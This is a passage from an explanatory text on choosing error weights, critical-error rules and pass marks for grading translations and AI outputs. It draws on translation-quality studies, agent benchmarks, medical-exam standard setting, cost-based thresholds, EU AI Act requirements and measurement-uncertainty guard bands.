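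Thresholds so close to 100 are hard to read, so the 2024 version lets buyers stretch the scale. Suppose a buyer allows 20 points per 1,000 words and wants the pass mark to be 85. Each point then lowers the score by 15/20, or 0.75, and a text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words gets 100 − 15.6 × 0.75 = 88.3. Stretching makes scores easier to compare across kinds of text without changing any verdict.

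Dividing penalty points by text length affects verdicts. With a limit of 10 points per 1,000 words, one 25-point critical error fails any text shorter than 2,500 words, but a longer text with the same error can pass. Many organizations that use penalty points therefore add a critical-error rule.

### Errors in long texts

Dividing the number of errors by length assumes that readers will tolerate seven times as many errors in a text seven times as long. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for only three or four. Lommel and colleagues think that readers become more alert to errors after noticing a few.

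Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, replace the straight line with a curve:

points allowed = a × ln(1 + b × words)

The buyer supplies two points on the curve. In their example, a buyer accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words, which makes *a* about 3.69 and *b* about 0.00288.

| Words | Points allowed in proportion to length | Points allowed by the curve |
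|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 |

The two methods stay within 20% of each other only between about 580 and 1,460 words.

The evidence for the curve comes from surveys of quality managers at three large companies. The managers said how many errors, mostly minor ones, they would accept in samples of different lengths, and were told to go by feel instead of calculating. The answers from one company were one error per page for samples of two to five pages, then 6, 7 and 8 errors for seven, ten and twenty pages. These answers support a stricter limit for long texts but no extra leniency for short ones, because the tolerance was exactly proportional to length up to five pages. The managers were also judging imagined samples, and a manager who says eight errors are too many might still accept a real translation with ten.

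Gladkoff and colleagues also appeal to the Weber–Fechner law, a finding from psychophysics that each further unit of a stimulus adds less to what people feel. But if the tenth error bothers a reader less than the first, readers should be more forgiving of long texts, so the law seems to support the opposite conclusion. The alertness that Lommel and colleagues describe is a better explanation.

Whether the limit should follow the curve depends on how people use the text. Someone who reads a whole report meets every error in it, but someone who looks up one page of a manual meets only the errors on that page, so a proportional limit makes more sense for the manual. The curve also gives translators a reason to split their work. A 5,000-word translation is allowed about 10 points if the buyer judges it whole, but 25 if it is judged as five separate parts. A contract that uses the curve therefore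 has to define what counts as one text.

### Why a short sample can't support a score

Suppose the limit is 10 minor errors per 1,000 words, and a translation has 20 per 1,000. A 100-word sample passes if it has at most one error. Samples of that length from this translation contain two errors on average, but if errors fall at random, 41% of them will pass. With a 1,000-word sample, the translation passes only about 1% of the time.

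Real errors cluster, which makes short samples even less reliable. Evaluators also disagree about where an error begins, what type it is and how severe it is. These differences tend to even out over many errors, but in a short sample one of them can decide the verdict. Lommel and colleagues therefore advise against scoring samples of fewer than about 250 words. They recommend using statistical quality control for these, which is based on the risks of a wrong verdict rather than a score. They add that even 2,000 words leave considerable uncertainty and that a stable score takes about 3,400.

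They make an exception when the sample is the whole text. The shop grades all of a 100-word complaint reply, so unread text isn't a concern. But graders may still disagree about whether an error is major or critical, and in a reply that short, one such disagreement changes the total by 20 points per 100 words.

### Galen's drugs in English

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a critical-error rule can change the results. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each translated 20 ancient Greek passages by the second-century physician Galen. Half came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two experts checked each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then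 agreed on the errors and their severity.

Zainaldin and colleagues used the weights 1, 5 and 25 and divided by length. A score of 95 or more was a high pass, meaning that a reader could grasp Galen's main claims from the translation. A score from 87 up to 95 was a low pass, meaning that the translation gave the gist but might mislead on points of substance. Anything lower failed. They then graded the same translations again and failed any that contained a critical error.

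| | High pass | Low pass | Fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, points only | 20 | 9 | 1 | 96.7% |
| *On Mixtures*, with critical-error rule | 20 | 6 | 4 | 86.7% |
| Drug recipes, points only | 9 | 10 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Drug recipes, with critical-error rule | 9 | 4 | 17 | 43.3% |

Six translations of the drug recipes passed on points, with scores from 88.3 to 90.5, but failed under the critical-error rule because each had exactly one critical error. Three were by Claude, two by Gemini and one by ChatGPT. Most critical errors in the drug recipes involved the names of minerals and plants or the properties of drugs. A reader who doesn't know Greek can't tell when a fluent recipe names the wrong ingredient.

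These six passed because the limit was loose. A pass mark of 87 allows 13 points per 100 words, 13 times as many as the MQM buyer allows by requiring a score of 99. Judging by the published scores, the six translations were about 280 to 350 words long, so one critical error lowered the score by 7 to 9 points, and a translation could still pass with several smaller errors. With a pass mark of 95, the critical-error rule would have changed no verdicts, since no translation with a critical error scored that high. Zainaldin and colleagues also chose their cutoffs after inspecting the scores, which is reasonable in a first study but would be unfair to a supplier.

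Average scores also hid the problem. Without the three hardest passages, the drug recipes averaged 93.1, close to the 95.2 for *On Mixtures*. But only 62% of the remaining recipe translations passed under the critical-error rule, compared with 87% for *On Mixtures*.

Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the critical-error rule for readers who can't check the Greek. They think points alone may suit experts, who can find and correct an isolated error.

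### When one error causes another

Adding up points assumes that each error does its harm independently of the others. Lommel and colleagues concede that this is untrue, since some errors occur only because of an earlier one. If a translator misreads the name of a plant and repeats the mistake five times, the text could lose 25 points or 125, depending on how the evaluator counts repeats. The requirement should therefore include a rule for counting them.

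Caps on errors or penalty points create the opposite problem. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of machine translation by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), limited evaluators to marking the five worst errors in each segment, usually a sentence. *MQM-APE* (2024) caps the penalty at 25 points per segment, so a sentence with one critical error scores the same as one with three. That does little harm when researchers average thousands of sentences, but it hides the worst failures from anyone who needs a verdict on a single sentence.

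Rubrics for AI outputs often use a similar sum. Each criterion the output meets adds its points, criteria for bad behavior subtract points, and the grader divides the total by the highest possible score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, point out that this treats the criteria as independent. In their example, a patient's penicillin allergy is the only reason the rubric should reward other antibiotics and penalize recommending amoxicillin (a kind of penicillin) without a warning. In a plain sum, good advice on other matters can also outweigh the dangerous recommendation.

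Dhole and colleagues had language models turn rubrics into short programs, which can include conditions and overrides. On three sets of paired answers, the best program picked the better answer 53%, 91% and 75% of the time. A language model that applied the original rubrics did so 52%, 76% and 62% of the time. However, each of the programs' figures is the best of nine, and the experiment still added up the criteria with equal weights, so it doesn't show whether overrides between criteria work better than a sum.

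### Is a critical error as bad as 25 minor ones?

The evidence for counting a major error as five minor ones is fairly good. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and found that 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked the errors in each segment and also gave it an overall score. The error counts predicted those scores best when a major error counted as 4.8 minor ones. The same person gave both judgments, so the agreement may be partly due to habit. Error counts also predicted the overall scores better when they were not divided by length.

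Neither study tested the weight of a critical error. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because what counts as critical depends on the use. They gave 25 points only to a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors. They note that an earlier MQM standard recommended weights of 1, 10 and 100. Lommel and colleagues argue that weights should increase steeply with severity because the risk does, but they let users choose other values.

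Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, varied the weight of a critical error. They used 5,538 emotional posts from Chinese social media, translated into English by Google Translate and checked by two translators for lost emotion. They repeatedly drew two random samples, ranked the scores in each, and compared the rankings. With weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, the rank correlation was 0.27. With 15 or 25 for a critical error, or with weights of 1, 3 and 9, it was about 0.05. They therefore chose 10, which they say MQM recommends.

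This is weak support for 10. Even 0.27 is low, and two random samples contain different posts, so it's unclear why their rankings should match under any weights. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the weights reflect the harm an error does, since the ranking might be very stable even if every critical error counted as zero.

The Galen study allows a more direct test, because Zainaldin and colleagues published the error counts for every translation. Rescoring the drug recipes with other weights and the same pass mark of 87 gives these numbers of passes:

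| Weights for minor, major and critical | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 1, 5, 25 with critical-error rule | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

The models stay in nearly the same order whatever the weights, but the number of passes falls from 23 to 13. The choice among these weights therefore matters little when comparing models, but it does matter when deciding whether to publish a translation. A weight of 46 would have failed every translation here that contains a critical error. In a longer text even 46 would be too low, so a team that wants such errors always to fail the output needs a critical-error rule.

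### Weights in a new task

Researchers often carry the weights over to new tasks without testing them. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, used weights of 1, 5 and 25 to score single sentences translated to and from Arabic dialects. They divided the total penalty by the number of words and set any negative score to zero. In a ten-word sentence, one major error lowers the score to 50, and two lower it to zero, the same as one critical error. The steep weights are meant to separate major errors from critical ones, but in short sentences that difference largely disappears. The averages can still help to compare models, but the scores are little help in judging which sentences are acceptable.

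Weights that experts choose for a particular task can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was only about 0.2. In 10 rubrics it was negative, so the less necessary criteria tended to earn more points.

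Past decisions are a better source of weights. Lommel and colleagues describe an organization whose evaluators had always marked errors but decided separately whether a translation was acceptable. They had failed some translations with two or three errors and passed others with twenty. The organization worked out how many errors, on average, separated a pass from a fail. It then tried several sets of weights, chose the one that came closest to that threshold, and tested it on new translations. Evaluators still report when a score conflicts with their own impression.

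The shop could do the same with a few hundred old replies that employees accepted or rejected. Those replies will contain too few critical errors to determine how much one should count, though, so the shop will have to decide that based on the harm such an error could do.

It should then check how much the verdicts depend on the exact weights. *CAPE* (2026), which describes a system that ranks software flaws by urgency, tested this by halving each weight in turn, then raising it by half, adjusting the other weights to compensate and ranking the flaws again each time. Most changes made little difference, but halving either of two weights noticeably reordered more than a third of the 30 test cases, so those are the two weights worth setting carefully.

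For a pass-fail decision, the shop should count changed verdicts instead of changed ranks. If it halves the weight for accuracy and scales up the other two, reply B drops from an average of 8.0 to exactly 7.0 and only just passes. An employee should check any reply that close to the pass mark before the shop sends it.

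## Choosing the pass mark

A team that has settled its rubric, weights and floors still has to choose a pass mark. Nothing so far explains why the shop's is 7. With a pass mark of 8.2, reply B would fail, and at 8.5 reply A would fail too.

### The same agents at five pass marks

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of pass mark matters in *EverydayBench*. They gave AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, so each task has a set of conditions that an acceptable result must meet instead of a reference answer.

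Programs check whatever they can, such as arithmetic, and a language model compares the agent's claims with the web pages the agent cites. GPT-5.4 receives these findings and scores each component of the result from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of levels 1, 3 and 5. Each task has about four components. A result passes if its weighted average score is at least 85% of the maximum and no component scores below 3.

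An output that scores 4 on every component gets 80% and fails. Huang and colleagues point out that passing requires top scores on a substantial share of the rubric. This shows how demanding the pass mark is, but it is not evidence that users would reject work that falls below it.

They also recalculated the results with other pass marks. The bottom row compares each ranking of the 19 main configurations (each a model together with the software that runs it) with the ranking at 85%.

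| Share of runs that pass | Mark 75% | Mark 80% | Mark 85% | Mark 90% | Mark 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 configurations | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.71% | 75.32% | 54.55% | 33.77% | 11.69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.82% | 74.03% | 54.55% | 33.77% | 15.58% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.95% | 40.26% | 24.68% | 15.58% | 7.79% |
| Rank correlation | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

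Opus 5.5 succeeds on 86% of the tasks or on 12%, depending on the pass mark. Raising the mark from 85% to 95% lowers its success rate by 43 percentage points, more than the 30-point gap between it and the low-cost Haiku 5.5 at the 85% mark. Some of this steepness is arithmetic. With four equally weighted components, one point on one component is worth 5%, so each column requires one more point than the last.

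The ranking, by contrast, hardly changes between pass marks of 75% and 90%. Opus or Fable has the highest pass rate at every mark, though GPT-6 Astra ties with them at 90%. A buyer who only wants the best agent can therefore ignore the pass mark, but it matters to one deciding whether to leave trip planning to Opus. The benchmark doesn't settle that question, because an agent can rank first at every mark and still not be good enough for the job.

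Without the floor, only five more of the 1,463 runs would have passed. But a floor of 3 still lets an output pass with only partial work on something essential. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays asks for a quick market check. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but did not look up the local rules. If a grader gave that component 3 and three others of equal weight 5 each, the response would score 90% and pass, even though the plan fails if the area bans such rentals.

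### A pass mark belongs to one way of grading

On 72 components, Huang and colleagues' grader agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (weighted kappa averaged 0.63, against 0.64 between the annotators). It was somewhat worse than people at judging whether a web page supports a claim (0.71 against 0.81). When the researchers planted 472 faults, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page, the grader's checks caught 91% of them but also wrongly flagged 12% of unaltered claims. When the grader scored the same 77 outputs five times, the average ranged from 85.5% to 86.3%.

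These are good results for component scores and averages, but they don't show how many pass-fail verdicts are right. If the grader and a person differ by one point on one of four components, an output can drop from 85% to 80% and fail.

Changing the grading procedure changes the scores much more. Huang and colleagues graded the same 50 outputs in three ways. The average score was 50% under the full procedure, 67% when the grader had the rubric but not the results of the arithmetic and source checks, and 61% when it gave a single overall score. A pass mark of 85% would therefore be far more lenient without those checks. A team that uses a pass mark from another benchmark also has to use that benchmark's full grading procedure.

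An output's score can also depend on when it is graded. When the researchers regraded one set of outputs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The outputs had not changed, but prices and other details on the cited pages had. New runs a month later showed no such decline, so the agents hadn't become worse. For advice that depends on current facts, a pass is valid only for a limited time, and a shop that stores such answers should regrade them before use.

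The severity of a grader can matter more than its procedure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested model graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with a pass mark of 600 points. The most severe of the cheap graders wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. The researchers then used 100 essays with reference scores to correct for the grader's average severity. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% of all the essays and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got 26% wrong. The correction removes a constant difference in severity, but not disagreement about particular essays. The reference scores also contain errors, so some of the 26% may not be grading errors.

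In the same test on a second set of essays, a trained rater wrongly failed 4% of them when another trained rater's scores were the standard. Uncorrected model graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

### Matching competent people

One way to justify a pass mark is to show that competent people reach it, as Berry did when he required a program to find as many stop signs as people do. EverydayBench's leaderboard has no human entry, so readers can't tell whether passing 55% of the tasks is poor or about what a good human assistant would manage.

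The shop could set a human baseline for complaint replies as follows.

1. Choose the people who would otherwise do the work. For the shop, these are its ordinary support staff, not its best writer.
2. Give them the same complaints and records as the model, and the time they would normally have.
3. Mix their replies with the model's, and have graders score them all without knowing who wrote which.
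4. Choose a point in the range of the employees' scores.

The average is usually too high a pass mark for single replies. Suppose the employees' replies average 78 out of 100, and a tenth of them score below 62. A pass mark of 78 would reject about half the employees' replies, and about half those of a model that writes as well as they do. If the manager is content with all but the worst tenth of the employees' replies, 62 is a better mark for an item verdict. The average of 78 is more useful for the system verdict, where the shop compares the model's average with the employees'.

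A human baseline sets a low standard if the people in it perform poorly, for example if they are overworked support staff whose customers already complain about them. A rubric without a word limit can also favor the AI, which can easily write at length.

A model and an employee may also get the same score but make errors that do different amounts of harm. An employee who misreads the returns policy misleads a few customers before a colleague notices, but a model with the same misreading may mislead everyone who asks about returns that week. The shop may therefore tolerate fewer such errors from the model than from any one employee.

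### How examiners find a pass mark

Many medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to decide which students are good enough to treat patients. Students move between stations and deal with simulated patients while examiners fill in checklists. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a review of South African practice, calls the traditional 50% pass mark arbitrary because it may not correspond to the competence a doctor needs.

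Exam specialists distinguish relative standards, which depend on how the other candidates do, from absolute standards, which depend on what a candidate must be able to do (*Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students' Characteristics Model on Reliability*). A model that ranks first on a leaderboard has met a relative standard, but a shop deciding whether to send an AI-written reply needs an absolute one.

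Angoff's method doesn't require any outputs. A panel imagines replies that are only just acceptable and estimates what share of them would meet each criterion. Suppose the panel's average estimates are 95% for the refund, 85% for the timing, 70% for what to do with the broken kettle and 50% for a proper apology. Such replies would then meet an average of 3 of the 4 criteria, so the pass mark is 75%. South African examiners use a modified version when there are few candidates.

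The weakness is that the panel has to guess which criteria a barely acceptable output would meet. People with years of experience with weak students may guess well, but weak AI outputs can fail in unfamiliar ways. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate of any configuration on looking things up, 56%, but passed only 18% of the analysis tasks. A panel used to employees whose writing and facts are about equally good may guess badly when the reply comes from a model.

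Borderline regression works from real outputs. The examiner fills in the checklist and separately gives an overall rating, which includes a category such as "borderline". A straight line through the results then shows which checklist score goes with a borderline performance. Suppose the shop does this with ten replies, rated from 1 (clearly unacceptable) through 3 (borderline) to 5 (excellent):

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
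|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rubric score | 40 | 48 | 68 | 56 | 70 | 70 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 92 |

The average rating *r* is 3.3 and the average score *s* is 69. The slope of the best-fitting line is

sum of (r − 3.3)(s − 69) / sum of (r − 3.3)² = 182 / 16.1 = 11.3

and the line is

score = 31.7 + 11.3 × rating

At a rating of 3 the score is 65.6, so the pass mark is 66.

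Simpler methods give slightly different marks for the same replies. The borderline group method, which *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* also describes, sets the mark at the average score of the borderline cases alone, which is 63 here. The contrasting groups method sets the mark where it best separates outputs that people consider acceptable from those they consider unacceptable. Here the acceptable replies score 70 or more and the unacceptable ones 68 or less, so the mark would be 69 or 70. The organization that Lommel and colleagues described did something similar when it worked out how many errors separated accepted translations from rejected ones.

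Reply 3 shows the limits of all three methods. It scores 68 although its rater found it unacceptable, perhaps because it makes a false promise, as reply A did. Raising the mark to 69 would fail it, but another reply like it might score 85, so the shop still needs its critical-error rule.

Ten replies are also far too few. The 95% confidence interval for the borderline score runs from about 60 to 71, and three of the ten replies have scores inside it. The South African review warns that borderline regression needs many candidates. The shop should use a few hundred replies, including some from weaker models, because a good model may produce hardly any that people rate 1 or 2.

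The pass mark also depends on the rating at which the shop reads the line. The school in *Standard setting made easy* uses a rating of 2 out of 5, which it labels "need more efforts". The examiners in *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* used 3.5, the middle of a six-point scale. If the shop used a rating of 2, its pass mark would be 54 instead of 66, and eight replies would pass instead of seven.

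Fitting a straight line through the ratings assumes that they are equally far apart. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* questions that assumption. If the shop's raters use "borderline" for replies only half a step better than a 2, "borderline" should count as 2.5, which lowers the pass mark to 61.

Some examiners add a safety margin. *How to set the bar* raises the total pass mark by one standard error of measurement:

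standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − α)

Here α is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently replies that score well on one part of a checklist also score well on the others. With an α of 0.75 and the shop's standard deviation of 16.7, the margin is 8.4 and the pass mark rises to 74. Reply 3 now fails, but so does reply 6, which its rater found acceptable.

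When a language model does the grading, the overall ratings need to come from people who haven't seen the rubric scores. If the model supplies both, its rating may repeat its score, and the shop will learn only what the model considers borderline.

### What each mistake costs

These methods take no account of what a wrong verdict costs. Suppose the probability that a reply is acceptable is *p*, a false accept costs *A* and a false reject costs *R*. Sending the reply costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and holding it back costs *pR*. Sending is cheaper when

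(1 − p)A < pR

which means

p > A / (A + R)

If a false accept does nine times as much harm as a false reject, the shop should send a reply only when it is more than 90% likely to be acceptable. This threshold depends only on the ratio, so the harm can be measured in any unit.

*A* is the extra cost of accepting a bad output instead of rejecting it. Suppose sending a bad reply costs the shop $20 in refunds and lost business, and rewriting each rejected reply takes $2 worth of an employee's time. Rejecting a bad reply still costs $2, so *A* is $18, *R* is $2, and the required probability is again 90%.

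To turn this into a pass mark, the shop needs to know how likely a reply with a given score is to be acceptable. It can find out by having employees judge a large sample of old replies without seeing the scores. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Rubric score | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share acceptable | 20% | 55% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

With a required probability of 90%, the pass mark is 80. If the two errors are equally bad, the required probability is 50% and the mark is 60. If the replies gave advice about medicine doses and a false accept were 99 times as bad as a false reject, the required probability would be 99%. No group of replies reaches 99%, so a person would have to check every one.

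If a team sets a pass mark without considering how much harm each kind of error does, using the grader can be worse than failing everything. With the essay grader, after correction, 16% of essays were false accepts and 10% were false rejects. If a false accept did 9 units of harm and a false reject did 1, the average harm per essay would be 0.16 × 9 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.54 units. Failing every essay unread would do at most 1 unit of harm per essay. The grader might still be useful in this case, but only with a higher mark.

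The difficult part is estimating the losses from each kind of error. Small mistakes in these estimates matter little, since even doubling *A* from 9 to 18 raises the required probability only from 90% to about 95%. But the losses often fall on different people. The customer who goes to the party without a present bears much of the loss from a false accept, while the shop bears all of the loss from a false reject. A shop that counts only its own losses will therefore set the pass mark too low for its customers.

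The probabilities can also go out of date. A new model might write so persuasively that the grader gives 85 to replies that are acceptable only 80% of the time. The shop therefore has to rebuild the table whenever it changes the model or the grader.

### Taguchi's case against the line

With any pass mark, an output that barely passes counts the same as a perfect one. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer who worked on quality in manufacturing, argued that this is wrong because loss grows steadily as a product moves away from its target. He described the loss with a quadratic formula:

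loss = k(y − m)²

Here *y* is the measured value, *m* is the target, and *k* converts the squared distance into money. For word errors in a call transcript, the target is zero. If correcting a transcript with a 10% error rate costs the customer $4, *k* is 4/10², or 0.04.

| Word error rate | 2% | 5% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per call | $0.16 | $1.00 | $3.92 | $4.08 |

With a limit of 10%, the first three transcripts pass and the fourth fails, even though the third is almost as bad as the fourth and far worse than the first.

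Comparing suppliers by pass rate can lead a buyer to choose the worse one. Suppose every transcript from the first supplier has a 9% error rate, while the second supplier's transcripts have a 3% error rate in 95 calls out of 100 and a 12% error rate in the other five. The first supplier's transcripts all pass, but the average loss is $3.24 per call. The second supplier's fail 5% of the time, but the average loss is $0.63 per call. Unless a 12% error rate is dangerous, the buyer should prefer the second supplier.

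Taguchi's formula can also give a limit. Suppose the supplier can correct a transcript for $1 before delivery. The loss to the customer reaches $1 at an error rate of 5%, so the supplier should correct every transcript above 5%, even though the customer's limit is 10%. Correcting a transcript below 5% would cost more than the loss it prevents.

The quadratic shape is mostly a convenience. It approximates many smooth curves near the target, but real losses may behave differently. Noise too faint to notice does a listener almost no harm, while one wrong digit in a dose can do all its harm at once. Squaring is also hard to justify for rubric levels, because nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 4 is as large as the step from 3 to 2.

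Despite these objections, a team should report the average loss, or at least the average score, next to the pass rate. The two measures can rank systems very differently. On EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol running in the software Qwen Code came eighth of 19 by pass rate, at 85%, but seventeenth by average score. A user who can spot and discard the failures may care more about the pass rate, while someone who has to use every output should look at the average.

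### Who may set the mark

These procedures can inform the pass mark, but someone with authority still has to choose it. JCGM 106, the international guide to measurement uncertainty in pass-fail testing, treats tolerance limits and acceptance limits as business or policy decisions that depend on what happens when quality falls short. A tester can report that 16% of verdicts are false accepts, for example, but whoever is accountable for the consequences has to decide whether that is tolerable.

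European law leaves much of this decision to the company that provides the AI system. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that marks students' work but ordinarily not AI that replies to a shop's complaints. Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, so a buyer with a stricter pass mark can check whether the system meets it.

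Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. A provider that chose its pass mark after seeing the scores, as Zainaldin and colleagues did in their study of Galen, would not meet the testing requirement.

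The duty to reduce risk resembles Taguchi's view in one respect, since a provider can't stop improving a system just because it falls within a limit. Lawyers still have to work out how far the duty goes. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

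Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as marking exams, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

Those standards are unlikely to supply a pass mark either. The draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Germany's public consultation on it closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A separate standard on accuracy is at an earlier stage. The German project began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The standard's planned scope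 is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, so it can hardly specify the right error rate for a clinic.

An inspector will find it easier to confirm that a pass mark exists than to decide whether it is right. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide treats whether accuracy and error rates are documented as a yes-or-no check, but says that the suitability of the thresholds needs an assessment in context.

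The people who write the standards have some influence over what counts as a good justification, and outsiders can't easily follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A provider that sets its own pass mark has a conflict of interest, because a lenient mark lets it sell sooner. The shop has the same conflict on a smaller scale. Its support manager knows what an employee's time costs, but someone who deals with angry customers should help estimate the harm from a false promise. Before the test, they should write down the mark, both estimates, and the exact grader and rubric the mark applies to. A colleague who thinks the mark is too low can then challenge a particular estimate.

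## Deciding pass or fail when the measurement is uncertain

After choosing a pass mark, a team still has to compare it with a measurement that may be slightly wrong. Suppose the shop will let its model answer complaints only if at least 90% of the replies are acceptable. Employees grade 400 replies and accept 368, or 92%. A different 400 might have given 89%, so the shop can't pass the model just because 92 is more than 90.

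Engineers face the same problem when a part measures close to its limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) contains the full text of the guide JCGM 106. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which works to align countries' rules for scales, meters and other measuring instruments.)

### Testing a drinks can

In one of the guide's examples, a metal drinks can must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals (kPa). This is a tolerance limit, so it applies to the can's true strength. A laboratory pumps water into a can until it bursts and measures a strength of 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. The standard uncertainty is a standard deviation that describes how far the true strength is likely to be from the measured one.

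The measured strength is 19.7 kPa above the limit, or 2.3 times the standard uncertainty. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 99% probability that the can was strong enough.

The laboratory also needs a decision rule, which states in advance how the uncertainty will affect the verdict. In *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, the laboratory accepts the same can if the probability that its true strength meets the limit is at least 95%. A measured strength of 495.2 kPa would be above the limit of 490 kPa, but the probability would be only 73%, so the laboratory would reject the can.

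Instead of working out a probability for every can, the laboratory can calculate an acceptance limit once. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction only 5% of the time, so the acceptance limit is

490 + 1.645 × 8.6 = 504.1 kPa

The guard band is the 14.1 kPa between the two limits.

Some laboratories use no guard band and accept anything that measures within the tolerance limit. A can that measures exactly 490 kPa then has a 50% chance of being too weak. UKAS allows this rule only with a cap on the uncertainty, and an accredited laboratory must refuse a customer who asks it to ignore uncertainty. An AI team that wants to pass any system scoring 90% or more should likewise set a minimum number of outputs to test, because a weaker system could score 90% on ten outputs by luck.

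A guard band can also protect the party under test. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, then by the guide's calculation officers should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. At a reading of 107 km/h, there is a 99.9% probability that the driver was speeding.

Consumer's risk is the chance of a false accept, and producer's risk is the chance of a false reject. The guide illustrates both with a factory where about 10 of every 100 resistors are outside their tolerance. With a narrow guard band, inspectors reject nine of the 10 bad resistors and seven of the 90 good ones. The consumer's risk is therefore 1% and the producer's risk is 7%, both as shares of all the resistors.

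In *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, Phillips and Krystek (2014) treat the choice of decision rule as a business decision, like the choice of limits. Čop (2023) points out in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories* that a laboratory's customer bears the risk of a wrong verdict, because the customer specifies or at least accepts the rule.

### From cans to a 90% requirement

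A system verdict applies to the whole AI system. The quantity being measured is the share of acceptable replies among all those the system would write under the stated conditions. The shop's tolerance limit for this share is 90%, and for now the only uncertainty comes from the sample.

1. If the true share were exactly 90%, the observed share in samples of 400 would have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.
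2. The guard band is 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points.
3. The acceptance limit is therefore 92.5%, or 370 acceptable replies. (An exact calculation with the binomial distribution asks for 371.)
4. To show with the same confidence that the system fails the requirement, the shop would need a result of 87.5% or less.

The observed 92% lies between these limits, so it leans toward a pass but establishes neither a pass nor a failure. If the shop knew nothing else about the model, the odds that the true share is at least 90% would be roughly nine to one. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious it would be to wrongly pass the model or wrongly fail it, since 95% confidence is only a common convention.

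With 1,600 replies, the standard deviation is 0.75 points and the guard band is about 1.2 points. The acceptance limit falls to 91.2%, so an observed 92% passes.

The decision rule should state what happens to inconclusive results. UKAS gives examples of rules with a third outcome, such as "undetermined" or "retest". Retesting needs care because it gives a system more chances to pass by luck. If the shop grades a fresh batch of 400 after every inconclusive or failed test and counts only the best result, a system at exactly 90% has a 5% chance of passing each time and an almost 10% chance of passing at least once in two batches.

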